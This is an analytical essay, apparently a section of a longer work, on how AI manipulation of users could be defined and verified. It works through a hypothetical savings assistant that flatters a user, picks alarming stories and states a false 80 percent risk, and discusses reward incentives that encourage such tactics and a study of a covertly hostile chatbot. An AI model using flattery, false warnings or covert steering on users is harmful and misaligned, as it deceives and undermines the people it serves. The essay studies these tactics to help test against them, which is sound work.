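In the fourth test case, a saver tells an AI assistant how much money she wants to have when she retires, and the assistant steers her towards that goal. Call her Helen, and suppose that she wants £200,000 in 25 years' time. She has no savings yet and puts aside £300 a month, which grows by 0.25 percent a month after inflation. Over *n* months at a monthly growth rate *i*, a contribution of *C* a month grows to

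> *C* × ((1 + *i*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) / *i*.

Over 300 months, the contributions grow to about 446 times the monthly amount, so Helen's £300 a month will become about £134,000, whereas £450 a month would become about £201,000. Suppose also that she would endorse paying £450 under semi-ideal conditions. The assistant gets her to pay that much in one of four ways.

1. It shows her this calculation, and she decides that the goal is worth another £150 a month.
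2. It sends her true stories about people who ran short of money in old age, because it has learned that such stories make her act. She doesn't come to believe anything false, but she thinks about little else for a week.
3. It tells her that she has an exceptional head for money and that people as shrewd as she is pay £450. Her record is ordinary. She pays more to live up to the compliment.
4. It tells her that anyone who retires on £134,000 will almost certainly run out of money. For someone like her the chance is really 35 percent. She comes to believe that it is 80 percent, and pays more out of fear.

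The trickery account also depends on what the assistant thinks. Suppose that in its records it rates a week of worry as excessive, the compliment as groundless and the warning as false, and that we accept these ratings as judgements.

| | Bypassing (strict reading) | Covert influence | Trickery | Norm deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | not manipulative | ruled out | not manipulative | not manipulative |
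| True stories | not manipulative | not ruled out | manipulative | manipulative |
| Flattery | not manipulative | not ruled out | manipulative | manipulative |
| Exaggerated warning | not manipulative | not ruled out | manipulative | manipulative |

None of the four methods is manipulative under the strict bypassing test, because Helen thinks about each message before she acts on it. Under the loose reading, only the calculation would pass. The covert-influence verdicts assume that influence is covert unless she knows why the assistant picked the message. If it is enough that she can see the message, no row counts as manipulation under that test. The norm-deviation verdict on the stories is the least secure, since someone heading for a £66,000 shortfall perhaps *should* spend a week worrying about it.

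Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. We can similarly ask whether each method would still work if the assistant told Helen what it was doing. The calculation would work just as well. The stories might still work, because they are true and she does fear running short. The compliment would probably lose its appeal, and the warning would stop working as soon as she heard the real figure. This ranking is more useful than the table's, although the earlier experiments on defaults suggest that some influences still work very well when disclosed.

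### Does it matter that Helen benefits?

The norm-deviation test ignores whether Helen benefits. Philosophers with related definitions disagree about whether it should.

Barnhill counts a failing only if it is of a kind that usually harms people or is likely to harm the person on this occasion. Paying £450 is good for Helen, so the classification depends on whether the failing is usually harmful. If most people think about retirement too little, then thinking about it too much usually benefits them, and the stories are probably not manipulative by Barnhill's definition. The flattery still is, because people who give in to flattery usually lose by it. The warning could be classified either way, because an excessive fear of poverty makes people save, but a habit of believing alarming advisers costs them money.

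Renzo holds that a person can also fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Helen's good reason to pay £450 is the shortfall. If she pays to live up to a compliment, or because she believes a risk is more than twice as great as it is, she pays for the wrong reason. Both methods therefore count as manipulation if the assistant intentionally interfered with her reasoning. The stories are harder to classify on Renzo's account, because a dread of running short is at least close to the right reason.

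None of the methods manipulates Helen's choice under Tarsney's test, because each moves her to the £450 she would endorse. His separate test for deception compares her beliefs with those she would endorse. Suppose that she put the chance of running out at 20 percent before the warning, and would put it at 35 percent under semi-ideal conditions. If the warning moves her estimate to 80 percent, her error grows from 15 points to 45, so the warning is deceptive. The compliment is also deceptive if she believes it.

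| | Barnhill's clause | Renzo | Tarsney: her choice | Tarsney: her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | not manipulative | not manipulative | not manipulative | not deceptive |
| True stories | probably not manipulative | unclear | not manipulative | not deceptive |
| Flattery | manipulative | manipulative | not manipulative | deceptive |
| Exaggerated warning | unclear | manipulative | not manipulative | deceptive |

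The true stories pass both of Tarsney's tests, although Helen doesn't know that the assistant selects them by watching what has moved her before. The assistant could even push her past the amount she would endorse. She starts at £300 a month, £150 below that amount, so under the distance version of the test she could end up anywhere between £300 and £600 without the influence counting as manipulative. At £590 she might struggle to pay her rent. If on reflection she would think £590 worse than £300, the ranking version gives a more sensible answer, as it does for the chatbot user's bedtime.

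### Rewarding the assistant for Helen's success

Kenton and colleagues count a message as manipulative only if the target's response benefits the system that sent it. This condition could be read as a test for conflicts of interest, which an assistant that really served Helen would pass.

But suppose the developer trains the assistant by rewarding it whenever a user moves closer to her stated goal. Helen's higher contribution raises the assistant's score, so her response benefits it. The flattery and the warning also give her faulty mental states, so both are manipulative under the definition. The calculation is not, because it doesn't bypass her deliberation, give her a faulty mental state or pressure her. These verdicts seem right.

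If the developer instead rewards the assistant only for correct arithmetic, Helen's response to the same compliment no longer affects its score, and the definition treats the flattery as an error. So the condition is more likely to be met when the developer ties the assistant's reward closely to the user's success. An assistant rewarded for Helen's success has an incentive to flatter her whenever flattery helps her succeed.

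### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says this standard was meant to restrict what paternalists may do, not to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. He compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but to a destination she has chosen. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends.

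The comparison also shows a weakness of the standard. Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He would still reach his destination, and he might well judge himself better off than without the app.

The standard works best when people already have a clear preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it, and she is very glad when the university begins to enrol its staff automatically. The standard also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he had never started and is glad when the pictures on the packet make him quit. *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (Sugden, 2017), a reply to Sunstein, accepts both kinds of case.

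They disagree about people whose preferences depend on the influence. Sunstein imagines Mary, who would be equally content with a cheap, basic health plan or an expensive one, whichever was the default. He concedes that we can't use Mary's own judgement to choose the default. The designer then has to look at her welfare directly, or at what informed people pick when they must choose for themselves. He thinks the standard still rules out some nudges, such as one towards salad for a diner who turns out to dislike it.

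Sugden thinks there is a deeper problem, because people's preferences vary with context. He argues that a nudge changes the context rather than replacing an old preference with a new one. Suppose a doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he will lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a website that stresses the risks, and wishes he had refused. His judgement about what is good for him depends on how the choice is presented, so we can't use that judgement to decide how to present it.

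One might set aside the presentation and look for Thomas's latent preference, the one he would reveal if he were fully informed and made no psychological errors. Sugden replies that psychology gives no grounds for thinking that people have such preferences. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique powerful and explores how economists could fundamentally rethink measuring welfare to avoid paternalism. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions don't rely on latent preferences, but what Helen endorses under them could still vary with context, just as the bedtime depended on which folder the user read.

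How much this matters depends on how many people have settled preferences that they fail to act on. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden objects that almost anyone could agree to this, and that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather know how many people use devices to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose users locked about 3,000 accounts a week by pressing a "panic button". That is roughly 0.1 percent of users in a week, or at most 6 percent in a year. However, most of the firm's users may not have had a gambling problem, and people who lack self-control may fail to press the button.

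### Stated, inferred and conflicting goals

Helen told the assistant what she wanted, but not what she would give up to get it. Suppose she also wants to visit her brother in Canada every year, which costs £1,800, the same as a year of the extra £150 a month. Taking both goals into account, she would endorse paying £360 a month. Her current £300 is £60 below that amount, and £450 would be £90 above it. If the methods reliably move her further from the amount she would endorse, the distance version of Tarsney's test counts all of them as manipulative, including the sound calculation. The arithmetic is still correct, but the assistant has helped her with one goal at the expense of another.

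An assistant might also infer a goal nobody has told it about. If Helen reads a lot of articles about early retirement, the assistant might conclude that she wants to retire early, although she may be reading them for a friend or daydreaming. If it then sends her more such articles and she reads those too, the evidence for its guess will seem to grow. She can't correct the guess until the assistant tells her what it has inferred.

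Goals can also conflict over time. Sunstein describes people with self-control problems as part planner and part doer, and thinks a nudge should strengthen the planner. This fits Tonya's case if she regards her wish to go back as a temptation. But people also abandon goals for good reasons. If Helen stopped saving because she had become seriously ill and wanted to spend the money now, an assistant that treated every departure from her stated goal as weakness would push her in the wrong direction.

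### Two experiments with chatbots

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 people to set personal goals, such as running a marathon or learning Python, with one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The others guided people step by step, either without further help or with suggestions, feedback or both. Guidance and feedback led to better goals and better plans for acting on them, but didn't make people more committed to their goals or more likely to say they would act on their plans. This influence was fairly open, since the feedback was a comment on what the user had just written.

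In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) measured progress as well. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. Another first answered written questions about their work and priorities. The third talked for about 22 minutes to Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The researchers analysed data from the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later.

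People who had talked to Leon rated their progress at 3.45 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.34 for the written questions and 3.02 for no support. Leon's advantage over no support was statistically significant (*d* = 0.33), but its advantage over the written questions was not (*d* = 0.08). People felt more accountable after talking to Leon than after answering the written questions (*d* = 0.43), and in a statistical analysis this feeling accounted for the small difference in progress. This is weak evidence that accountability caused the difference, which may be due to chance, and the researchers did not vary accountability separately. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

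The participants could see what Leon asked them, and they knew how accountable they felt because the researchers had them rate it. But for the career trial, Schimpf and colleagues list no measure of whether participants realised that feeling accountable might make them work harder. If the covert-influence test requires that knowledge, we can't tell from the trial how the test would classify Leon's influence.

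It is also unclear whether feeling accountable to a chatbot is fitting. The participants had to report their progress two weeks later, so the feeling had some basis. If a company's chatbot promised to check on a user's progress and never did, her feeling would be misplaced and *F* would be true. *J* would be true if a developer who thought the feeling absurd designed the chatbot to produce it. In both cases the user would be working towards a goal she had chosen.

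A chatbot may also affect which goals people choose. In an exploratory analysis, goals set with Leon scored 2.04 out of 4 for specificity, compared with 0.85 for those set after the written questions. Although the instructions asked for career goals, 70 of the 107 people in Leon's group set at least one goal that was not about their careers. This may have been good for them, but it means a system can partly shape the "stated goals" it later helps users pursue.

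The two experiments show that fairly open methods can help people a little. Neither tested flattery or exaggeration, so they don't show whether manipulative methods would help people more.

### Supporting autonomy and wronging the person

If manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, Irving seems to have a good defence. Tonya decided to leave, and he helped her stick to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her career options and her ability to think critically about herself.

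Yet it would have been better for Irving to find another way to help. According to the encyclopedia, this suggests that what he did was *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong to some extent even if other considerations outweigh the wrong. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it for years, or could deny that he did anything wrong. The first answer fits the case better, because it explains why he should have looked for another way.

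Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation has much less to do with autonomy than people think. In her view, a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and an autonomous person might not object to some kinds of manipulation, such as those in courtship. One reply, suggested in the encyclopedia, is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen ends. This is usually true, but the exaggerated warning makes Helen more likely to achieve hers.

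The reply becomes stronger if we look beyond one decision, because a false belief that improves Helen's pension can spoil many of her other choices. She will go on believing that her chance of running out of money is 80 percent, so she may turn down a job she would love because it pays less, or refuse to lend her daughter money that she could easily spare. The flattery might also lead to bad choices if she comes to believe that she has an exceptional head for money and starts picking her own shares.

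Renzo's answer doesn't depend on such side effects. He argues that when I manipulate you into achieving your own goal, I still impose an end of mine, that you achieve it. I don't treat you as free to choose whether or how to pursue your goal. This seems right about Helen, who might have preferred missing her target to having software flatter her into reaching it. It seems less clearly right about Tonya if she would later be grateful that someone had stopped her by any means available.

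Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even *pro tanto* wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Even if he is right, his argument does not excuse the warning, because the warning deceives Helen. The argument would be most useful for defending the true stories.

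Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation can wrong someone by violating the terms of their relationship with the manipulator. A runner may expect her coach to tell her that she looks strong even when she looks terrible. Helen came to the assistant for help with her finances, and presumably expected accurate figures and sincere praise. She might agree to different terms if the assistant asked her what it should do when a sound calculation failed to motivate her. Irving may not have had time to ask Tonya what she would agree to.

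## Can the definitions be combined into one checkable property?

In the table below, "yes" means that the influence is manipulative under that column's definition. The bypassing column uses the strict reading, which requires that the target not deliberate at all. The covert-influence account offers only a necessary condition, but we treat it here as a complete definition. An influence counts as covert if the target doesn't know that it makes her more likely to act as she does, and couldn't easily find out.

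| Case | Bypassing | Covert influence | Trickery | Norm deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App default, original version | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| App default, maker sincerely thinks sharing helps users | yes | yes | no | yes |
| App default, with a notice | yes | no | yes | yes |
| App default, sharing really does help her | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cancer story, cynical official, read by Nadia | no | no | yes | no |
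| Cancer story, sincere official, read by Joan | no | no | no | yes |
| Fruit at eye level, employee told beforehand | yes | no | no | no |
| Surgeon quotes the survival rate | no | yes | no | no |
| Clara's clock, run by an assistant that lies if she asks | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Helen's exaggerated warning | no | no | yes | yes |
| Helen's calculation | no | no | no | no |

The surgeon correctly believes that the operation is best for his patient. The patient considers it carefully but doesn't know that the wording affects her. The employee picks up an apple without thinking and gives it no more attention than it deserves. Some of the other verdicts depend on where a threshold is set. For example, if Helen had to know why the assistant chose its warning, the warning would count as covert.

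### Does any definition imply another?

None of the four definitions implies another. For each of the twelve ordered pairs, there is a case that meets the first definition but not the second.

| Meets | but not bypassing | but not covert influence | but not trickery | but not norm deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing** | – | App with a notice | App, sincere maker | App, sharing helps |
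| **Covert influence** | Clara's clock | – | App, sincere maker | App, sharing helps |
| **Trickery** | Helen's warning | App with a notice | – | App, sharing helps |
| **Norm deviation** | Helen's warning | App with a notice | App, sincere maker | – |

Each definition also has a case that it alone classifies as manipulative: the employee for bypassing, the surgeon's patient for covert influence, Nadia for trickery and Joan for norm deviation. Every pair of definitions therefore has a second counterexample if someone disputes one of the earlier cases.

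Three of the verdicts don't determine the fourth, because all sixteen combinations of the four yes-or-no verdicts are possible. Eleven are in the first table, and we can produce the other five by changing a fact or two. For instance, if the surgeon is sincere but wrong about the operation, his choice of words is manipulative under only the covert-influence and norm-deviation accounts.

Some of the definitions do imply others if we rewrite them. If "bypassing reason" means bypassing *conscious* reasoning, the bypassing and covert-influence accounts are roughly the same. If a norm-deviation account also requires the influencer to see the target's state of mind as faulty, as on one reading of Renzo, then anything that meets it also meets the trickery account. But the other three definitions don't imply the bypassing account, even if "bypassing" is read loosely to cover any non-rational influence,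 because Clara reasons faultlessly from what her clock shows.

In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) raises a similar question about deception. He warns that people may argue past each other when they unknowingly disagree about what "manipulation" and "deception" mean.

Developers run a similar risk when they try to prove that a system is safe. Suppose a company proves that its assistant never manipulates anyone under the trickery account. The assistant could still leave users like Joan much too frightened, because her case is manipulative under the norm-deviation account but not under the trickery account. A proof that a system is free of manipulation under one definition carries over to a second only if the second implies the first. None of the four definitions implies another, so no such proof carries over. It might still be weak evidence that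 the system is free of manipulation in the other senses, since many real influences are manipulative in several senses at once.

### What a specification has to supply

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes what such a proof would involve. It proposes that AI systems used where failure is dangerous should come with a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The guarantee has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

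The specification can mention only things that the world model represents. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, we can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For a chatbot, that means how its replies relate to the user's messages. A specification based on the norm-deviation account would need a world model that includes what the user believes, fears and is paying attention to.

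Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. We could define harmful advice by its results, but then the world model has to be very detailed, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts. Or we could require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then we need a reliable way to find out what it believes. We face the same choice with the norm-deviation and trickery accounts. "Manipulative" is also at least as vague as "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague predicate because there are edge cases where people disagree about whether someone was harmed.

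People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could describe a set of ways in which each person might behave, and that the verifier could check the specification against all of them. Under this cautious approach, if the possible readers include Joan, who already overestimates the risk, the cancer story fails for everybody, even though it would have helped Nadia. A bare statement of the true figure would pass, since nobody who believed it would end up further from the truth. Such a guarantee would therefore tend to push an assistant towards dry statistics.

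Small errors in the world model also compound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a model of the user is wrong about one message in a hundred, the guarantee for a 50-message conversation falls to 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything that people might want in every context. At level 1, a pool of human judges decides. At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language, such as "the assistant must not manipulate its users" with a second model as the judge. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but trained neural networks recognise some of its concepts. We could write the covert-influence test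 this way, with a network that estimates whether the user is aware of the influence. The formula would be precise, but it would still rely on an imprecise estimate of awareness.

### Which facts can a tester find out?

Each of the four tests needs different facts, and some also need a judgement that no experiment can supply.

| Input | Test | Where to find it | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
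| Whether the influence works through deliberation (*D*) | Bypassing | Experiments with people | What counts as rational deliberation |
| Whether the target is aware of the influence (*A*) or easily could be (*E*) | Covert influence | Transcript for notices, people for whether they understood them | How easy is "easily" |
| What the influencer is trying to make her think or feel, and whether it regards this as faulty (*J*) | Trickery | A company's documents, or a model's internals and behaviour | Whether a model's internal states count as judgements |
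| What she actually comes to think or feel (*s*) | Norm deviation | Experiments with people, before and after | Little |
| Whether that state of mind is faulty (*F*) | Norm deviation | Public facts, for beliefs | How much fear, guilt or attention is fitting |

A transcript is the easiest evidence to get, but it settles very little. It can't distinguish Nadia's case from Joan's, or a cynical official from a sincere one, because the words are the same. It can show that the assistant made a false statement, but not that the user believed it. Under the covert-influence account, a transcript may be enough to clear a system if it contains an explanation nobody could miss, but it can't establish that a user didn't notice something less obvious.

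Experiments with people can supply much of what is missing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that the researchers had given it a harmful objective. Some participants used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and told them what its objective might be. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards that objective than those of participants without the interface. This effect is much larger than the one researchers found when they told people about defaults, perhaps because the interface warned people about a hostile adviser rather than describing a setting.

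Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, and their experiment shows that a tester can measure changes in belief. The researchers knew that the objective was harmful because they had chosen it, but a tester who finds that a commercial assistant shifts people's beliefs would still need a standard for deciding whether the new beliefs are worse. Participants' awareness of the influence was also less clear-cut than *A* suggests. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant said that the chatbot had seemed to be pushing, "but I didn't know how". The covert-influence test requires a yes or a no, and neither seems quite right for this participant.

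The trickery account concerns what the influencer is attempting, so applying it takes the least evidence about users and the most about the model. If researchers learn to read a model's judgements from its internals, the trickery test will be much easier to run, but the norm-deviation test will still depend on how much fear a danger deserves.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose that a tester has somehow obtained all four verdicts. She still needs a rule for turning them into one.

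**Any one suffices.** This rule counts influence as manipulative if it meets any of the four definitions, which covers every case in the first table except Helen's calculation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition has this form, since it defines manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. So does Kenton and colleagues' definition for language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that joining two accounts with "or" doesn't explain what the cases have in common. This is a serious objection to a theory but matters less for a safety test. The rule's great advantage is that a system that passes the test is free of manipulation under all four definitions. This makes passing it what Dalrymple and colleagues call a "conservative" requirement, meaning one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

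The drawback is a large number of false alarms. The rule classifies the canteen's arrangement as manipulation even though the employee knew about it and agreed to it. It also repeats the worst errors of the norm-deviation test, which, as stated, counts a friend's honest mistake about the time of your train as manipulation.

If an act must meet every definition to count as manipulation, only the original app default qualifies, and its maker could avoid the label by adding a notice. Iago's treatment of Othello doesn't qualify, because Othello does deliberate. Patricia Greenspan proposed a milder combination, in which manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. The encyclopedia objects that some manipulation seems to involve only one of them, such as peer pressure from people who say nothing false.

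Under a majority rule, which requires at least three votes out of four, five of the eleven cases are manipulative: the four versions of the app default and Clara's clock. Iago is a manipulator again. Helen's exaggerated warning gets only two votes, although it is close to a plain lie, and its classification depends on how we count the definitions. If trickery and norm deviation, which the encyclopedia groups together, share a single vote, the warning has one vote out of three and is not manipulative. If we add Mills's account as a fifth definition, since she too judges reasons by the influencer's standard, the warning has three votes out of five and is manipulative.

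We could instead use a graded score, giving each definition a weight and adding up the weights of the definitions a case meets. This suits the subject in some ways, because fear can be slightly or wildly excessive and a notice can be more or less easy to find. Sapir Handelman suggested something similar in 2009, placing influences in a space with dimensions for pressure, lying and control. But the order of the cases depends on the weights. Clara's clock scores higher than the app with a notice if hiding an influence counts as worse than bypassing deliberation, and lower if it counts as less bad. We couldn't settle which is worse by measurement. A developer deciding whether to release a product would also have to choose a cut-off, which turns the score into a yes-or-no test.

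Scores also become less reliable if developers train systems to keep them low. Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An assistant penalized for false statements and frightening words might learn to influence people with true stories and a soothing tone.

### Can a system that sets defaults satisfy the broadest rule?

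Of these rules, only "any one suffices" would satisfy supporters of all four definitions, but a system that has to set a default may be unable to follow it.

Some of the app's users tap "Continue" without thinking. Whether data sharing is on or off by default, some of them end up with a setting they would have rejected if asked. Either default changes what people do without any deliberation, so either is manipulative under the strict bypassing test. One such user is enough to break the rule, and a popular app will have thousands.

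Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be fully satisfied, at least in principle. A rule that forbids both "on" and "off" fails this requirement. It is also useless as guidance, because a maker breaks it with either setting and so has no reason to prefer the better one.

The designer might toss a coin for each user. Under the trickery account, this probably wouldn't count as manipulation, because he is no longer using the setting to make anyone believe anything. But a user who ends up with sharing on still hasn't deliberated, still doesn't know that defaults affect her, and may still assume that the designer chose the best setting for her. Because random defaults remove good aims as well as bad ones, they may also leave more users with the wrong setting than a well-chosen default would. In the invented figures for the app that sells data, 700 of 1,000 users have the wrong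 setting when sharing is on, and at most 200 when it is off. With a coin toss, the expected number could be as high as 450.

Forcing everyone to choose removes the default, but the question still needs wording, and one of the buttons has to come first. A user who taps the top button without reading is in the same position as one who taps "Continue". Randomizing the button order would spread this effect evenly between "yes" and "no" without making anyone deliberate. Forced choice can also lead to more mistakes, as it did in the version of the app that uses the data to fix crashes. An assistant that talks to people can't ask them to choose everything, because it has to mention something first each time it answers a question.

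A better repair is to apply the bypassing condition only to influences that the system could have avoided. Most settings must have some default, so setting one would no longer break the rule by itself. The exemption wouldn't excuse a maker who switches sharing on to exploit a false belief, because the trickery and norm-deviation conditions would still apply. A careful maker could satisfy the amended rule, at least for users whom the default doesn't mislead. But someone would have to decide which influences were avoidable and how hard they would have been to avoid, and a supporter of the bypassing account could fairly object that the proof no longer covers her definition.

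### Noggle's mistake account

The definitions' verdicts would not need combining if each definition described part of the same thing, and Noggle has proposed what that thing is. He defended his "mistake account" in a 2025 book and discusses it again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this account, a manipulator influences people by getting them to make a mistake. The mistake is a faulty mental state in cases of trickery, and in cases of pressure it is an *akratic* choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. For example, a parent who gives in to nagging buys her child a phone while still thinking that she shouldn't.

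This is an attractive idea, because trickery and pressure otherwise seem to have little in common. Cohen doubts that pressure works through akrasia, and the encyclopedia considers it an open question whether Noggle's claim will convince people. It is easy to think of awkward examples. The parent might decide, quite sensibly, that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with her physician might think the relationship matters more than the drug. Neither acts against her better judgement, yet both seem to have been under manipulative pressure. Noggle could answer that pressure which makes giving in the sensible choice is more like a threat or a bribe than manipulation. That may be right about some cases, but it would mean that the more unpleasant a nagging child becomes, the less manipulative he is. (The *Journal of Practical Ethics* has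 since given the two philosophers a debate, with an article by each and a reply by each.)

Even if Noggle is right, his account unites only trickery and pressure, and most of the disagreements in the first table are about something else. To apply it to Nadia and Joan, we have to know whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. The influencer's standard reproduces the trickery column, and an objective standard reproduces the norm-deviation column. The surgeon's patient and the employee make no mistake on either standard, so the account implies that nobody manipulates them, which supporters of the covert-influence and bypassing accounts would deny. A tester using the account would also need to know what the target herself thought it best to do.

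### Cluster concepts and human labels

Perhaps there is no single property to find. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but that none of them is necessary and none is sufficient. Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view. He holds that manipulation is a *cluster concept*, meaning that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles clear examples of manipulation. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor is more apt if the influencer

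- intends to influence the target in this way,
- gets into her head,
- exploits her psychological weaknesses,
- isn't transparent,
- has effects on her that she doesn't want, and
- departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Many of these features come in degrees, and Cohen thinks there is no clear boundary between influences that are manipulative and influences that aren't.

This explains the first table rather well. Each of the four definitions picks out part of the cluster, so they mostly agree about Iago and disagree about canteens. It also means that a verifier can't prove that a system avoids manipulation, because there is no boundary to check against. The natural substitute is to learn the concept from examples, as in a level 4 specification. People would label many influences as manipulative or not, and a neural network would learn to imitate their labels.

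This works only if the people agree. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 students whether dialogues from film scripts contained mental manipulation. Three students read each of the 4,000 dialogues, and all three agreed on 2,915 of them, or 73 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.596.

We can roughly reconstruct that figure from the published counts. Any two students who read the same dialogue agreed about 82 percent of the time. But about two thirds of all the answers were "yes", so two students answering at random in those proportions would have agreed about 55 percent of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

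> (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a later paper, covers detecting manipulation in conversations among several people. Five students labelled each dialogue, and their agreement was lower, with a kappa of 0.429. They recognised anger and shaming fairly easily but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

These figures are respectable, and far better than the agreement between experts and laypeople on Google DeepMind's harder cases. But the task was easier than the one a tester of AI systems would face. Screenwriters usually want the audience to know what a character intends. Wang and colleagues also selected dialogues by searching the scripts for phrases typical of manipulators and by using a trained classifier, so manipulation is much more common in the collection than in ordinary conversation. They gave the student annotators tutorials and written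 instructions, and their own definition requires that the influence benefit the manipulator. The students were therefore to some extent applying a definition, rather than replacing one with their own judgment.

A more basic problem is that the annotators saw only a transcript. Hiring more of them might improve agreement, but their labels still couldn't show whether the user ended up with an excessive fear or whether anyone intended her to, because a transcript leaves those facts out. A system can learn from the labels what people find manipulative in a transcript, which is useful for spotting suspicious conversations.

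### Managing without a general definition

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, it is more useful to identify the specific feature that makes people complain of manipulation and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable.

A developer who took Barnhill's advice might forbid Helen's assistant to state a risk that differs from the best available estimate, praise users without grounds, or choose stories by watching what has alarmed a user before. A tester could check the first rule against published figures and the third against the assistant's code and records, but the second would still require some judgement. People would only have to decide whether an assistant should select true stories in that way, not whether the stories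 were manipulative.

A list is limited because it covers only the tricks somebody has thought of. A system that learns from results could find others, and is more likely to if the list rules out the easy ones. A general definition was supposed to prevent this. The two can be used together, so that the system must obey the list and people use a vaguer idea of manipulation to help decide what to add to it.

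In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover everything. He offers two quite different ones and says there are others. He also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for this purpose if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. One of his opening examples is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in compulsory fees. A regulator could require the advertised price to include every compulsory charge and enforce the rule by comparing the advertisement with the bill. She wouldn't need to know what the hotel's managers believed or whether the guests had deliberated.

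An approximate definition works for a regulator partly because courts can deal with the cases it handles badly. An automatic verifier will apply the definition exactly as written, even in those cases.

The remaining option is for a developer to stipulate in its specification that "manipulative" means, for instance, "tends to make users' beliefs about a listed set of facts less accurate". This is legitimate and gives testers something definite to measure. But if the company then advertises an assistant that is "proven not to manipulate", most customers will take this to cover flattery, guilt trips and hidden aims as well, which need not make their beliefs about the listed facts less accurate. It would be more honest to name the property the company tested.

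Someone also has to choose which definition to stipulate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk a society accepts from AI systems, and the same seems true of how an assistant may influence its users. A company that sells the assistant has an interest in a definition under which its product already counts as non-manipulative.
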